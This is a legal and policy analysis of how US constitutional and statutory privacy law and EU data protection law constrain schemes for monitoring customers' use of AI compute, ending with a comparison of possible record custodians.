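Customers may accept a monitoring scheme that a court later strikes down. In the United States, whether a court upholds a scheme depends mostly on what kind of record the government wants and who has to look for it. The table shows what federal investigators generally need to get one American customer's records from a compute provider.

| Type of record | Examples | What investigators generally need |
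|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing data | Name, IP address, means of payment | A subpoena, which some agencies can issue without a judge |
| Usage metrics | Chip-hours, dates, telemetry | A subpoena for session times and type of service; probably a court order for the rest |
| Content the provider can read | Code, training data, weights | A search warrant |
| Encrypted content | The same, when only the customer has the key | A warrant for the scrambled files, and the customer's help to read them |

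These rules apply to demands about a particular customer. A law requiring providers to report all their largest customers would raise further problems, because officials would have no reason to suspect most of those customers.

### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "unreasonable searches and seizures". It restrains only the government, so a customer who challenges monitoring must first show that the government, or someone acting for it, did the monitoring (a requirement called state action). The customer must then show that the monitoring was a "search", which usually means it intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If it was, officials who want evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only after finding probable cause and specifying what they may search.

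For decades, people had little protection for records they gave to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips that the bank kept. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this "third-party doctrine", anyone who reveals information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the government.

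*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Without a warrant, police had obtained seven days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone from his phone company. The Court ruled that this was a search, because location records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques do, and because nobody who carries a phone can avoid creating such location records.

The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had a warrant that made Google search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google handed over anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. The government argued that it hadn't needed the warrant, since it took only two hours of data from people who had chosen to turn on the location service. Six of the nine justices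 disagreed. According to the majority opinion, the Fourth Amendment applies no matter how little data officials take, and people don't give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

For compute monitoring, the Supreme Court's ruling on location matters less than its comparison of location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Training data and model weights are much more like stored documents than deposit slips. The law firm Paul Weiss titled its memo on the decision *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. The law is probably heading toward that broader protection, but the Court decided only a case about phone locations, so a lower court could still treat a company's training data differently.

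Neither reason in *Carpenter* fits usage metrics well. A company's chip-hours don't show who visited a doctor, and because the company pays by the hour, it knows the provider counts them. Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, expected courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs like IP addresses, in which several appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy. *Chatrie* probably doesn't change that for companies.

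Detailed telemetry is a harder case. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that a city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could show what people were doing indoors. The court found the search reasonable because the city wasn't looking for crimes, but warned that shorter intervals or easier access for the police might change its conclusion. A power meter on a data centre is much easier to defend than one on a house, but this precedent would apply directly to a law that extended monitoring to gaming cards at home.

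*Chatrie* also affects schemes that begin with anonymous totals and then identify people in stages. The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each stage, but noted that the warrant contained very little about how police would choose whose data to examine more closely. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have found at least the last two stages unlawful. A regulator that plans to narrow a list of customers should therefore write down the criteria for each step in advance.

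### When a provider searches on the government's behalf

A provider may examine its customers' files without violating the Fourth Amendment, and the government may use what the provider finds, unless the provider is in effect acting for the government. Lu applies this rule to compute monitoring by analogy with cases about child sexual abuse material. American platforms must report such material if they find it, but they don't have to look for it.

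The Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company becomes a government agent. Some appeals courts look at whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others treat the company as a government agent if it performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated.

In a different *United States v. Miller*, from 2020, Google had compared the hashes of a user's files with those of known abuse images. The appeals court held that Google was not a government agent because no law had compelled it to make the comparison. Companies need little proof to show a motive of their own. In another case, it was enough for Facebook to state that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform.

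Lu concludes that a duty to report what a provider already knows is probably safe, and reads the January 2024 draft as requiring no more than that. A duty to inspect training data or models would be much riskier. No public record shows providers doing this for their own reasons, so a court would struggle to believe that they had started for any reason other than the new law.

There are two ways around this argument, and neither is very reliable. A provider could say that it scans to enforce its acceptable-use policy, which bans harmful activity. A government could also encourage scanning without requiring it. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railways' drug tests as government action even where federal rules only permitted them, because the government had made its preference for testing plain. Under the rule BIS issued in November,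 officials can infer knowledge from wilful avoidance of the facts. If a similar rule applied to data centres in the US, a provider that scanned every customer's work to avoid a penalty might count as a government agent under *Skinner*, even though no rule required it to scan.

Even when the provider acts for itself, officials may not look further than it did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an investigator opened email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed, and the appeals court ruled that this was a new search. *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) reached a similar result for an email that AOL had not opened. A nonprofit, the national clearinghouse, opened the email, but the court held that the clearinghouse was part of the government or acting for it. So having a nonprofit inspect files would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment.

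Two other appeals courts, including the one in the 2020 *Miller* case, disagree with *Wilson*. They reason that a hash match is so reliable that opening the file only confirms what the company already knew. That reasoning would be much weaker for workload classifiers, which make many more mistakes than hash matching and identify a type of work rather than a particular file. An official who opened a customer's code because software had labelled the job "training" would learn a great deal beyond that label.

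The Court in *Chatrie* did not decide exactly when the search took place. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy*, Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, would have held that the search began when the government made Google go through its customers' data, before the police saw any of it. On that view, compulsory scanning would be a search of every customer, including those it never flagged. So far only one justice has taken this position, but it would be a strong argument against screening content, even if only the provider's software read that content.

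Providers might use their terms of service to get customers' consent to searches, since a customer who consents can't object later. Lu found the courts divided on the effect of such terms. One court held that a user had agreed to Microsoft's scanning by accepting its terms, while in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) an appeals court ruled that a provider's right to access emails did not end the sender's privacy in them. Orin Kerr, a law professor, thinks the terms should be irrelevant to consent. The three largest cloud companies' terms don't say that they monitor content for the police, so the companies would have to add this before they could claim consent. If the government required them to add it and customers had no other provider to choose, the consent would hardly be voluntary.

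### Encryption and compelled speech

Lu argues that customers who encrypt their files have an especially strong claim to privacy, because encryption is the digital equivalent of locking a briefcase. Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or in a foreign language, and said the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from a government that manages to translate what they wrote. Lu replies that encryption keeps others out in a way that a language doesn't, because a skilled person can translate a language but nobody can guess a modern encryption key.

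The dispute matters less in the cloud than it seems. Kerr's argument is about what officials may do with encrypted text they already have. If they need a warrant to take the files from the provider, customers are protected whether or not they encrypted anything. Encryption adds a practical obstacle because investigators have to go to the customer for a readable copy. If the customer is a company, a court can order it to produce one, because companies, unlike individuals, can't invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination.

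The government might instead order the provider to build a tool that defeats the encryption. Lu believes that this would usually violate the First Amendment, which protects people from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. The argument has four steps:

1. Computer code can be speech. Appeals courts said so in two cases about encryption software around 2000, although one of those decisions was later withdrawn.
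2. A provider that has to write a decryption tool therefore has to speak.
3. The tool would contradict what the provider tells the public about privacy, so the government would be forcing it to express a view it rejects.
4. Such a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A tool that could open every customer's files fails this test, because very few of the files matter and dangerous customers can add encryption of their own.

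No court has settled whether ordering a company to write software is compelled speech. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI into a dead attacker's iPhone, and Apple objected on that ground. The FBI unlocked the phone another way before the court could decide. Lu accepts that an order about one phone is easier to defend than a general duty.

The first three steps are the weakest part of Lu's case. Several scholars argue that code written only to make a machine do something isn't speech, and a decryption tool that nobody outside the company reads is a good example. Lu's argument might also count against many safety and accounting rules, which oblige companies to write software they would rather not write. Lu answers that encryption is part of how providers present themselves to the public. But a provider could change its advertising to match the law. It would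 lose customers, but it wouldn't be contradicting its own advertising. Lu's point about breadth is more convincing. It matches the European Court of Human Rights' reasoning in *Podchasov* and doesn't depend on treating code as speech.

Lu's reading of the First Amendment is better supported when applied to reports. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may make companies disclose purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information if this isn't unduly burdensome. A customer's name or chip-hours should easily meet that standard. A provider's opinion on whether a model could help with cyberattacks probably wouldn't, because the provider would be guessing. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court reasoned that the reports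 forced companies to state opinions on contentious subjects.

### What the statutes add

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects customers even where the Constitution doesn't. It covers "remote computing services", which offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network. Renting out AI chips fits that description well. The act limits what customer information the government may demand from such a company and what the company may share voluntarily.

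**Identity and billing data.** Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, means of payment, session times, type of service and temporary network addresses. Most of the fields in BIS's 2024 draft are on this list.

**Usage metrics.** Session times are only part of a usage record. To get more detailed data, such as telemetry, investigators probably need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A regulator making a routine check has no criminal investigation to which the records could be relevant.

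The Stored Communications Act protects files that a customer sends for storage or processing, and whatever the service creates by processing them. Although the act dates from 1986, its wording fits model weights fairly well. The protection applies only if the provider has no right to use the files for anything else, so broad terms of service could weaken it. The act still lets investigators obtain some stored content with only a subpoena and notice to the customer. *Warshak* held this unconstitutional for emails, and *Chatrie* makes it difficult to defend for other files.

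The limit on what companies may volunteer is the bigger obstacle to compute monitoring. A provider may not give customer records to a government body unless one of the act's exceptions applies, and the exceptions don't mention export controls or AI safety. Because a regulation can't override a statute, BIS couldn't safely order American providers to report their customers every year unless Congress added an exception or the customers consented. The reports required by the November rule largely avoid the problem because they name the companies that receive chips, not cloud customers.

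BIS can already issue administrative subpoenas under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These don't need a judge's approval beforehand, but the recipient can contest them in court. A court will usually enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's powers, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. These conditions are easy to meet, so subpoenas are a practical way to follow up on a single suspicious customer, but they don't extend to content.

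The same act has a confidentiality clause that bars officials from publicly releasing information they obtain through licence applications, reporting duties or investigations under the act, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still ask for the information, and other agencies can receive it for enforcement. The clause therefore does much more to keep a cloud company's information from its competitors than from the rest of the government.

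The clause also applies only to information collected under that act. The 2024 draft was based on the president's emergency economic powers, so the clause would not have automatically covered reports made under the draft. Providers would have had to rely on general law, which lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential business information and makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets.

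### Section 702 and customers abroad

Intelligence agencies can also get foreign customers' data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them collect communications from American providers without a warrant for each target, as long as the targets are not Americans and are believed to be abroad. A special court approves the general terms once a year. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A target can be a company, so the agencies could probably collect files that a Chinese AI developer keeps with an American cloud provider.

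They are not allowed to target Americans, but they do collect messages that Americans exchange with a target. The FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. It made 7,413 such searches in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the 119,383 it made in 2022.

In 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that must help. The law already covered remote computing services, including companies that rent out chips through the cloud. The new definition, which also appears in 50 U.S.C. § 1885, adds "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for hotels, homes and a few other kinds of place. According to the law firm ZwillGen, earlier court rulings had apparently excluded companies that merely had access to such equipment. The change therefore matters most to AI developers that own their chips but keep them in another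 company's building.

The Office of the Attorney General (2024) called the new definition a "technical amendment", and the Senate Intelligence Committee described it similarly in its *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, cites a New York Times report that the aim was to cover data centres for cloud computing. It says the administration chose much broader wording to hide which type of provider it wanted, because that was classified. EFF warned that the wording could cover landlords and maintenance workers. The campaign group Restore the Fourth reports that the provision has since become narrower but that its scope is still classified. A developer that rents space in a data centre therefore can't be sure whether the law covers the operator.

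EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) describes how the House voted down an extension of Section 702, the law behind this collection, on 11 June 2026. The law was automatically repealed the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection continues because the court approved a year of it in March, before the repeal, and the Brennan Center calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. Providers still have to comply, and McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that people on all sides expect legal challenges to fail. In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether Congress would revive the law through the annual defence bill. S. 4082, a bill before Congress, would extend the law for four years and repeal the wider definition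 of providers.

Civil-liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. That wouldn't help foreign customers, who have few constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a foreigner's property abroad, and in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A start-up in Malaysia therefore can't use most of Lu's arguments, though an American provider can still object to compelled speech whatever its customers' nationality. Statutes can protect foreigners more than the Constitution does. An appeals court ruled in 2011 that the Stored Communications Act protects foreign citizens' emails on American servers. But the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US investigators demand data that American providers store in other countries.

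### One reporting duty, step by step

Suppose Congress creates the register of very large users described earlier, which records only a customer's name, ultimate parent and range of operations. One of these customers is an American AI developer.

1. **State action.** The law compels the report, so the government is responsible for it. The provider can compile it from invoices and ownership checks without opening a file.
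2. **The customer's privacy.** The developer gave its name to the provider and knew that the provider was counting its chip-hours. A court would probably apply the third-party doctrine and find no search.
3. **The provider's own records.** The provider can object that the records belong to it. The closest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report large cash transactions. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that a much broader duty might go too far, which is a good reason to keep the threshold high. The Court also ruled in 2015 that hotels must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest registers before they face a penalty, and providers should have the same chance.
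4. **Compelled speech.** The name and the range are facts, so the report should pass under *Zauderer*. A box asking whether the developer's model is dangerous would put that at risk.
5. **The Stored Communications Act.** The act forbids the report as things stand. Congress has to write an exception for these fields and no others.
6. **Confidentiality.** The clause in the Export Control Reform Act applies only if Congress makes the register part of that act. Otherwise the new law needs a clause of its own.

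Section 702 plays no part, because the developer is American.

Suppose the developer says that it only ran a chatbot, and an official doubts this. With a subpoena, the official can get the developer's session times and payment details from the provider. Getting telemetry would probably require a court order, and therefore a criminal investigation, which is possible only if Congress has made it a crime to train such a model without approval. To read the developer's code, investigators would need a warrant, and a judge would have to find a "fair probability" that the files contain evidence of that crime. A high number of operations wouldn't be enough, because most companies that use so much compute have done nothing illegal. An employee's testimony might be enough, or telemetry that clearly contradicted the developer's account.

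## Meeting European data protection law

European law depends much less on a customer's nationality than the US Constitution does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, applies whenever a company established in the EU handles someone's personal data, wherever that person lives. A serious breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR does not cover data about companies, so a provider has to separate its compute records about people from those about companies before it knows which rules apply.

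### Which compute records are personal data

Personal data is information about a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An account holder's name clearly qualifies. The leading case on IP addresses is *Breyer* (2016), in which a German politician objected to government websites that logged their visitors' addresses. The websites' operators couldn't name a visitor, but the visitor's internet provider could, and German law gave the operators a way to obtain the name after a cyberattack. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that an address is personal data if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor that it is reasonably likely to use. A compute provider rarely needs outside help to identify a customer, because it stores the IP address with the customer's name.

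A sole trader's usage records are personal data because the business and the person are the same. A limited company's chip-hours are not personal data, but the file on the company usually names its directors, its shareholders and the employee who manages the account. The CJEU confirmed in 2025 that the contact details of a company's representative are personal data, even when they are disclosed only to show who may act for the company.

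Personal data inside a workload, such as a hospital's patient records, can include health information, which companies may use only under extra conditions.

An organisation that replaces names with codes before sharing data may still have duties to the people behind the codes. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU body that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, then sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that coded data is not always personal data for the recipient, who may have no way to identify the people concerned. But the body that collected the comments could identify those people, so it had to tell them about Deloitte in advance. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements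 and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

A provider might report individual renters' chip-hours to a regulator under random codes. If the regulator can order the provider to identify the customer behind a code, it has the kind of legal means that decided *Breyer*, and the report is probably still personal data. For a chip maker with no such power, the same report might be anonymous. Either way, the provider has to tell its customers who will receive the report.

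The definition is in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed it. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, member states kept the existing definition in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026 and added an amendment on standards for coded data. The European Parliament still had to settle its position, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described its political groups as far apart. A scheme designed now should therefore assume the current definition.

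### What the provider has to do

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A compute provider is normally the controller of its account and billing records but only a processor of the personal data customers run on its chips. If a hospital processes patient records on those chips, for example, the hospital remains their controller. A provider that searched the records on its own initiative would also become a controller, and would struggle to justify the search.

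Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. To bill an individual customer, the provider can rely on the contract. If an EU law required providers to report very large users to a register, the provider could rely on that legal obligation. Consent is a poor basis, because a customer who would lose access to the chips by refusing isn't choosing freely.

An order from the US government does not create a legal obligation under Article 6 of the GDPR, which recognises only obligations under EU law or a member state's law. Otherwise any government could override European privacy rules by passing a law of its own. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, confirms in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a foreign authority's request is neither a legal basis for using the data nor a ground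 for sending it abroad, though an international agreement can provide both.

Without an agreement, the provider's best option is usually "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data that it needs for a genuine interest of its own, unless the person's rights outweigh that interest. The EDPB accepts this basis for foreign requests only in exceptional circumstances, and says a company can't store data in advance to answer future law enforcement requests if doing so is unrelated to its business. A provider would reply that access to American chips is clearly part of its business. That argument reasonably supports checking a customer before signing a contract, but only weakly supports keeping a file on every customer's shareholders in case an official asks.

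The provider must also state a specific purpose, collect no more data than that purpose requires and delete the data afterwards. A report limited to the company's name, its ultimate parent and a range of operations should meet these requirements easily. Keeping records for five years, as US export regulations require, is harder to defend because that duty also comes from foreign law. The provider could keep the invoice, which European tax rules require anyway, and delete its research into shareholders once it has recorded the result.

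Processing that is likely to create a high risk for individuals requires an impact assessment beforehand. European regulators list nine signs of high risk, and any two are usually enough to require an assessment. Two of the signs are tracking individual renters over time and matching data from different sources, so a scheme that combined several providers' records on individuals would need an assessment. If the risk remained high despite safeguards, the provider would have to consult its privacy regulator before starting.

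Automated flags need particular care because the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the CJEU held that the score itself can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A workload classifier would raise the same problem if its label led a provider to suspend a freelancer's account.

### Blanket logging of customers

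CJEU judgments limit how far a government can make companies log everybody's activity. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for 6 to 24 months. The directive covered people with no link to serious crime and did not require officials to get independent approval before looking at the data. *Tele2* (2016) extended the reasoning to national laws. Member states may require companies to keep such data about particular groups or places to fight serious crime, but not about everyone.

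*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed some exceptions. A member state that faces a genuine and serious threat to its national security may order blanket retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or independent body. To fight serious crime, a member state may require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited period. It may also require them to keep basic identity details, which the Court considers less revealing, with no fixed time limit.

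Renting out chips is not usually a telecoms service, so these judgments apply to compute mainly by analogy. The analogy is fairly strong, because the Court reasoned similarly about airline passenger data in 2022. It held that states may keep a passenger's data beyond six months only if there are objective signs that the passenger is connected to terrorism or serious crime.

A European law that made providers record every customer's identity would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, if the government could show why it needed small customers' names. A duty to log every individual renter's sessions and network connections for a year would look much more like the directive that the Court struck down. Restricting usage logs to customers whose use approaches 10²⁶ operations would avoid most of this problem, because almost all of those customers would be companies.

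Calling a scheme a national security measure would not take it outside EU law. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but the Court held in 2020 that a law imposing duties on private companies must still respect EU rights. The exception for security threats concerns threats to the member state itself, so American fears about Chinese access to chips would not qualify unless a European government judged that the same danger threatened its own country.

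### Sending records to American authorities

A provider that sends personal data outside the EU needs a ground for the transfer as well as a legal basis for using the data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or agency's order is enforceable in the EU only if an international agreement supports it. The EDPB applies this rule whatever the agency calls its request, and treats giving an official a login the same as sending a file. If the provider is only a processor, it must promptly tell the customer about the request, unless European law forbids this, and should follow the customer's instructions.

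Article 48 doesn't cover an order that an American authority serves on an American parent company, which then asks its European subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a transfer ground before it hands anything over. If it has neither, the parent must break either American or European law.

The CLOUD Act makes this conflict more likely because it requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Providers can ask a court to cancel certain orders that would make them break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, meaning one that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The UK and Australia have such agreements, and the EU opened talks on one in 2019. A provider in a country without an agreement has to rely on older, vaguer rules about respect for foreign law.

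The CLOUD Act extends the reach of orders under the Stored Communications Act to data stored abroad, so investigators still need the appropriate subpoena, court order or warrant. It gives the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) no power to demand regular reports on all customers of a European data centre.

Europeans and Americans disagree about how much of a threat this is. EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) describes a memo of 23 November in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by 19 December. Rubio argued that other countries were using concerns about the act to justify policies that could disadvantage American companies, and that the act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules". The memo cited France's SecNumCloud, a cloud certification that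 includes safeguards against legal demands from outside the EU, and debates in Malaysia. It also cited the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026 to reduce dependence on foreign providers. That proposal would create EU-wide criteria for "sovereign" cloud services, and member states aim to adopt it in late 2027.

Rubio has a point, since American courts can review these orders. But European customers also worry about American intelligence agencies, whose surveillance twice led the CJEU to strike down agreements on data transfers to the US. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court found that this surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. The Court still let companies transfer data under standard contracts, but only if they checked that the destination's laws allowed the recipient to comply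 with the contract.

The third agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, is still in force. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November. In June, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The ruling put new pressure on the framework because the FTC enforces it and EU law requires independent oversight. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy group noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and argues that the whole structure has collapsed. In July, the EDPB asked for a review. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, replied that the ruling mainly affects commercial oversight, not access by governments.

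A pending appeal by the French member of parliament Philippe Latombe is probably more important for compute records. Latombe challenges bulk collection by US agencies and the independence of the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. That court is part of the US Justice Department and operates under an executive order, which noyb notes a president can change at any time. The EU's General Court dismissed Latombe's case, and he appealed to the CJEU.

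Companies' records have some protection too. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if access would conflict with European law, including the law on trade secrets. Where no international agreement applies, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, such as requiring orders to be specific and proportionate and allowing a court to review the provider's objections. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum amount of data. A demand for usage records on all large customers would probably not be specific enough.

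### Confidentiality under the AI Act

European regulators also collect compute information themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how much computation and time training took. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations or of learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, request access to source code, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

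Article 78 protects what the Commission and national authorities learn in this way, including trade secrets. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. These protections are stronger than the confidentiality clause in US export law, which lets the Commerce Secretary decide whether disclosure is in the national interest. But Article 78 doesn't override duties to give information in criminal cases, and it covers only information that authorities obtain under the AI Act. The act doesn't require cloud companies to report their customers' compute use, so a law that did would need to extend Article 78 to those reports.

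### A French provider with a Chinese-owned customer

Suppose a French cloud provider with no American parent rents 900 H100s to the French subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. The provider also rents a whole server to a freelance programmer. NVIDIA wants the provider to run its chip-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, and BIS wants to know who owns the customers.

NVIDIA's demand is a commercial condition, so Article 48 doesn't apply to it. The provider can send serial numbers and the country where the chips are, because neither is information about a person. But Fleet Intelligence also sends data on how busy each machine is, and for the provider, that data is personal when it comes from the freelancer's server. The provider would need to show why a location check requires it, which would be difficult. If NVIDIA is a member of the Data Privacy Framework, that solves only the transfer problem.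 Because the software is meant to support BIS audits, the provider should also assume that BIS may see the data, and use the contract to limit what NVIDIA passes on.

The 900 chips total about 14.2 million TPP, above the 12 million limit in BIS's November rule. The rule requires a licence but doesn't require the provider to file regular reports on its customers. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already providing such access "face future export restrictions" if they continue without a licence. If the provider has no other customers with a parent in the listed countries, it can stay under the limit by cutting the rental to 750 chips.

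If the customer needs all 900, the provider has to apply for a licence. The rule's headquarters test requires only company names and addresses, which are not normally personal data, although individual shareholders' names are. If BIS insists on those names, the Shenzhen parent could send them directly so that the provider doesn't export them.

If the provider has to send the names itself, it can't use the Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers to participating organisations but not to BIS. It would have to rely on the exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR, which the EDPB interprets as mainly for occasional transfers. A single application with three names might qualify, but a quarterly list of every customer's owners would not.

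| Requested data | Personal data? | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers and country | No | Send them |
| Telemetry from the freelancer's server | Yes, for the provider | Leave it out unless there is a proven need |
| Customer's ultimate parent and headquarters | Not normally | Send them with the licence application, marked confidential |
| Individual shareholders | Yes | Check them locally; let the parent send any names BIS needs |
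| Customers' files | Often | Tell the customer and refer BIS to official channels |

BIS could still refuse the licence because the application names too few people, and no European court could make it reconsider. A lasting solution would require an agreement between governments. Tax law offers a model. European banks report American customers' accounts to national tax authorities in Europe, which pass the data to the United States under such agreements, though this arrangement remains controversial. Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports that the leader of a group representing "accidental" US citizens has asked the EDPB to confirm that its limits on large-scale, systematic transfers still apply to automatic tax exchanges. A compute agreement would be easier to defend if it covered only companies above a high threshold and kept their shareholders' names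 in Europe.

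## Choosing who holds the records

Keeping shareholders' names in Europe partly means choosing a custodian, the body that keeps monitoring records and decides who may see them. Confidentiality laws bind every custodian, but hackers ignore these laws and insiders sometimes break them. A custodian's other goals therefore matter, as does who can put pressure on it.

| | Government agency | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Independent intermediary |
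|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it already knows | Export filings, licence applications | Sales, telemetry from some sites | Customers, bills, telemetry | Almost nothing |
| Motive to misuse records | Punishing critics, helping domestic firms | Steering scarce chips, protecting investments | Competing with its own customers | Pleasing whoever funds it |
| Who can compel it | Courts, Congress | The US government, in NVIDIA's case | Every country where it operates | The country where it is based |
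| Who can audit it | Inspectors general, Congress | Anyone a law or contract admits | Customers' auditors, privacy regulators | Anyone its charter names |
| Foreign customers' trust | Low | Fairly low | Highest for a local company | Depends on its base and funding |

### A government agency

BIS is the natural candidate to hold the records in the United States because it already enforces the export rules and can act on what it finds. But it may not have the staff to use a large register. The Center for AI Safety's campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop the smuggling it already knows about.

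Government databases have also leaked badly. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check files on 21.5 million people. BIS itself had to replace hundreds of computers in 2006 after hackers broke in through Chinese servers. The confidential reports that banks file about suspicious clients are the closest parallel to a register of cloud customers. A US Treasury official gave a journalist more than 2,000 of these reports, and news organisations around the world published stories based on them in 2020. The stories exposed failures by banks but also named clients whom no court had convicted of anything.

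A government can also use its power against a company it regulates. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that a federal judge found in August 2026 that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1 in September and rejected the claim of retaliation. It is therefore disputed whether the government abused its power, but it can clearly do an AI company great harm.

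Agencies have more outside oversight than private companies. Inspectors general can examine their files, and congressional committees can question their officials. But the president can weaken this oversight. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### The chip maker

NVIDIA has recently been learning much more about who rents chips from its customers. Early in November it was reportedly telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). By the end of the month, sellers of its chips were reportedly refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting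 to Chinese firms*). Enforcing such conditions requires asking who rents the chips.

Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds must now tell NVIDIA who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. NVIDIA declined to comment and has not published the requirements. To become official partners, cloud companies in Southeast Asia must reportedly also join Fleet Intelligence, which collects much more than location (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

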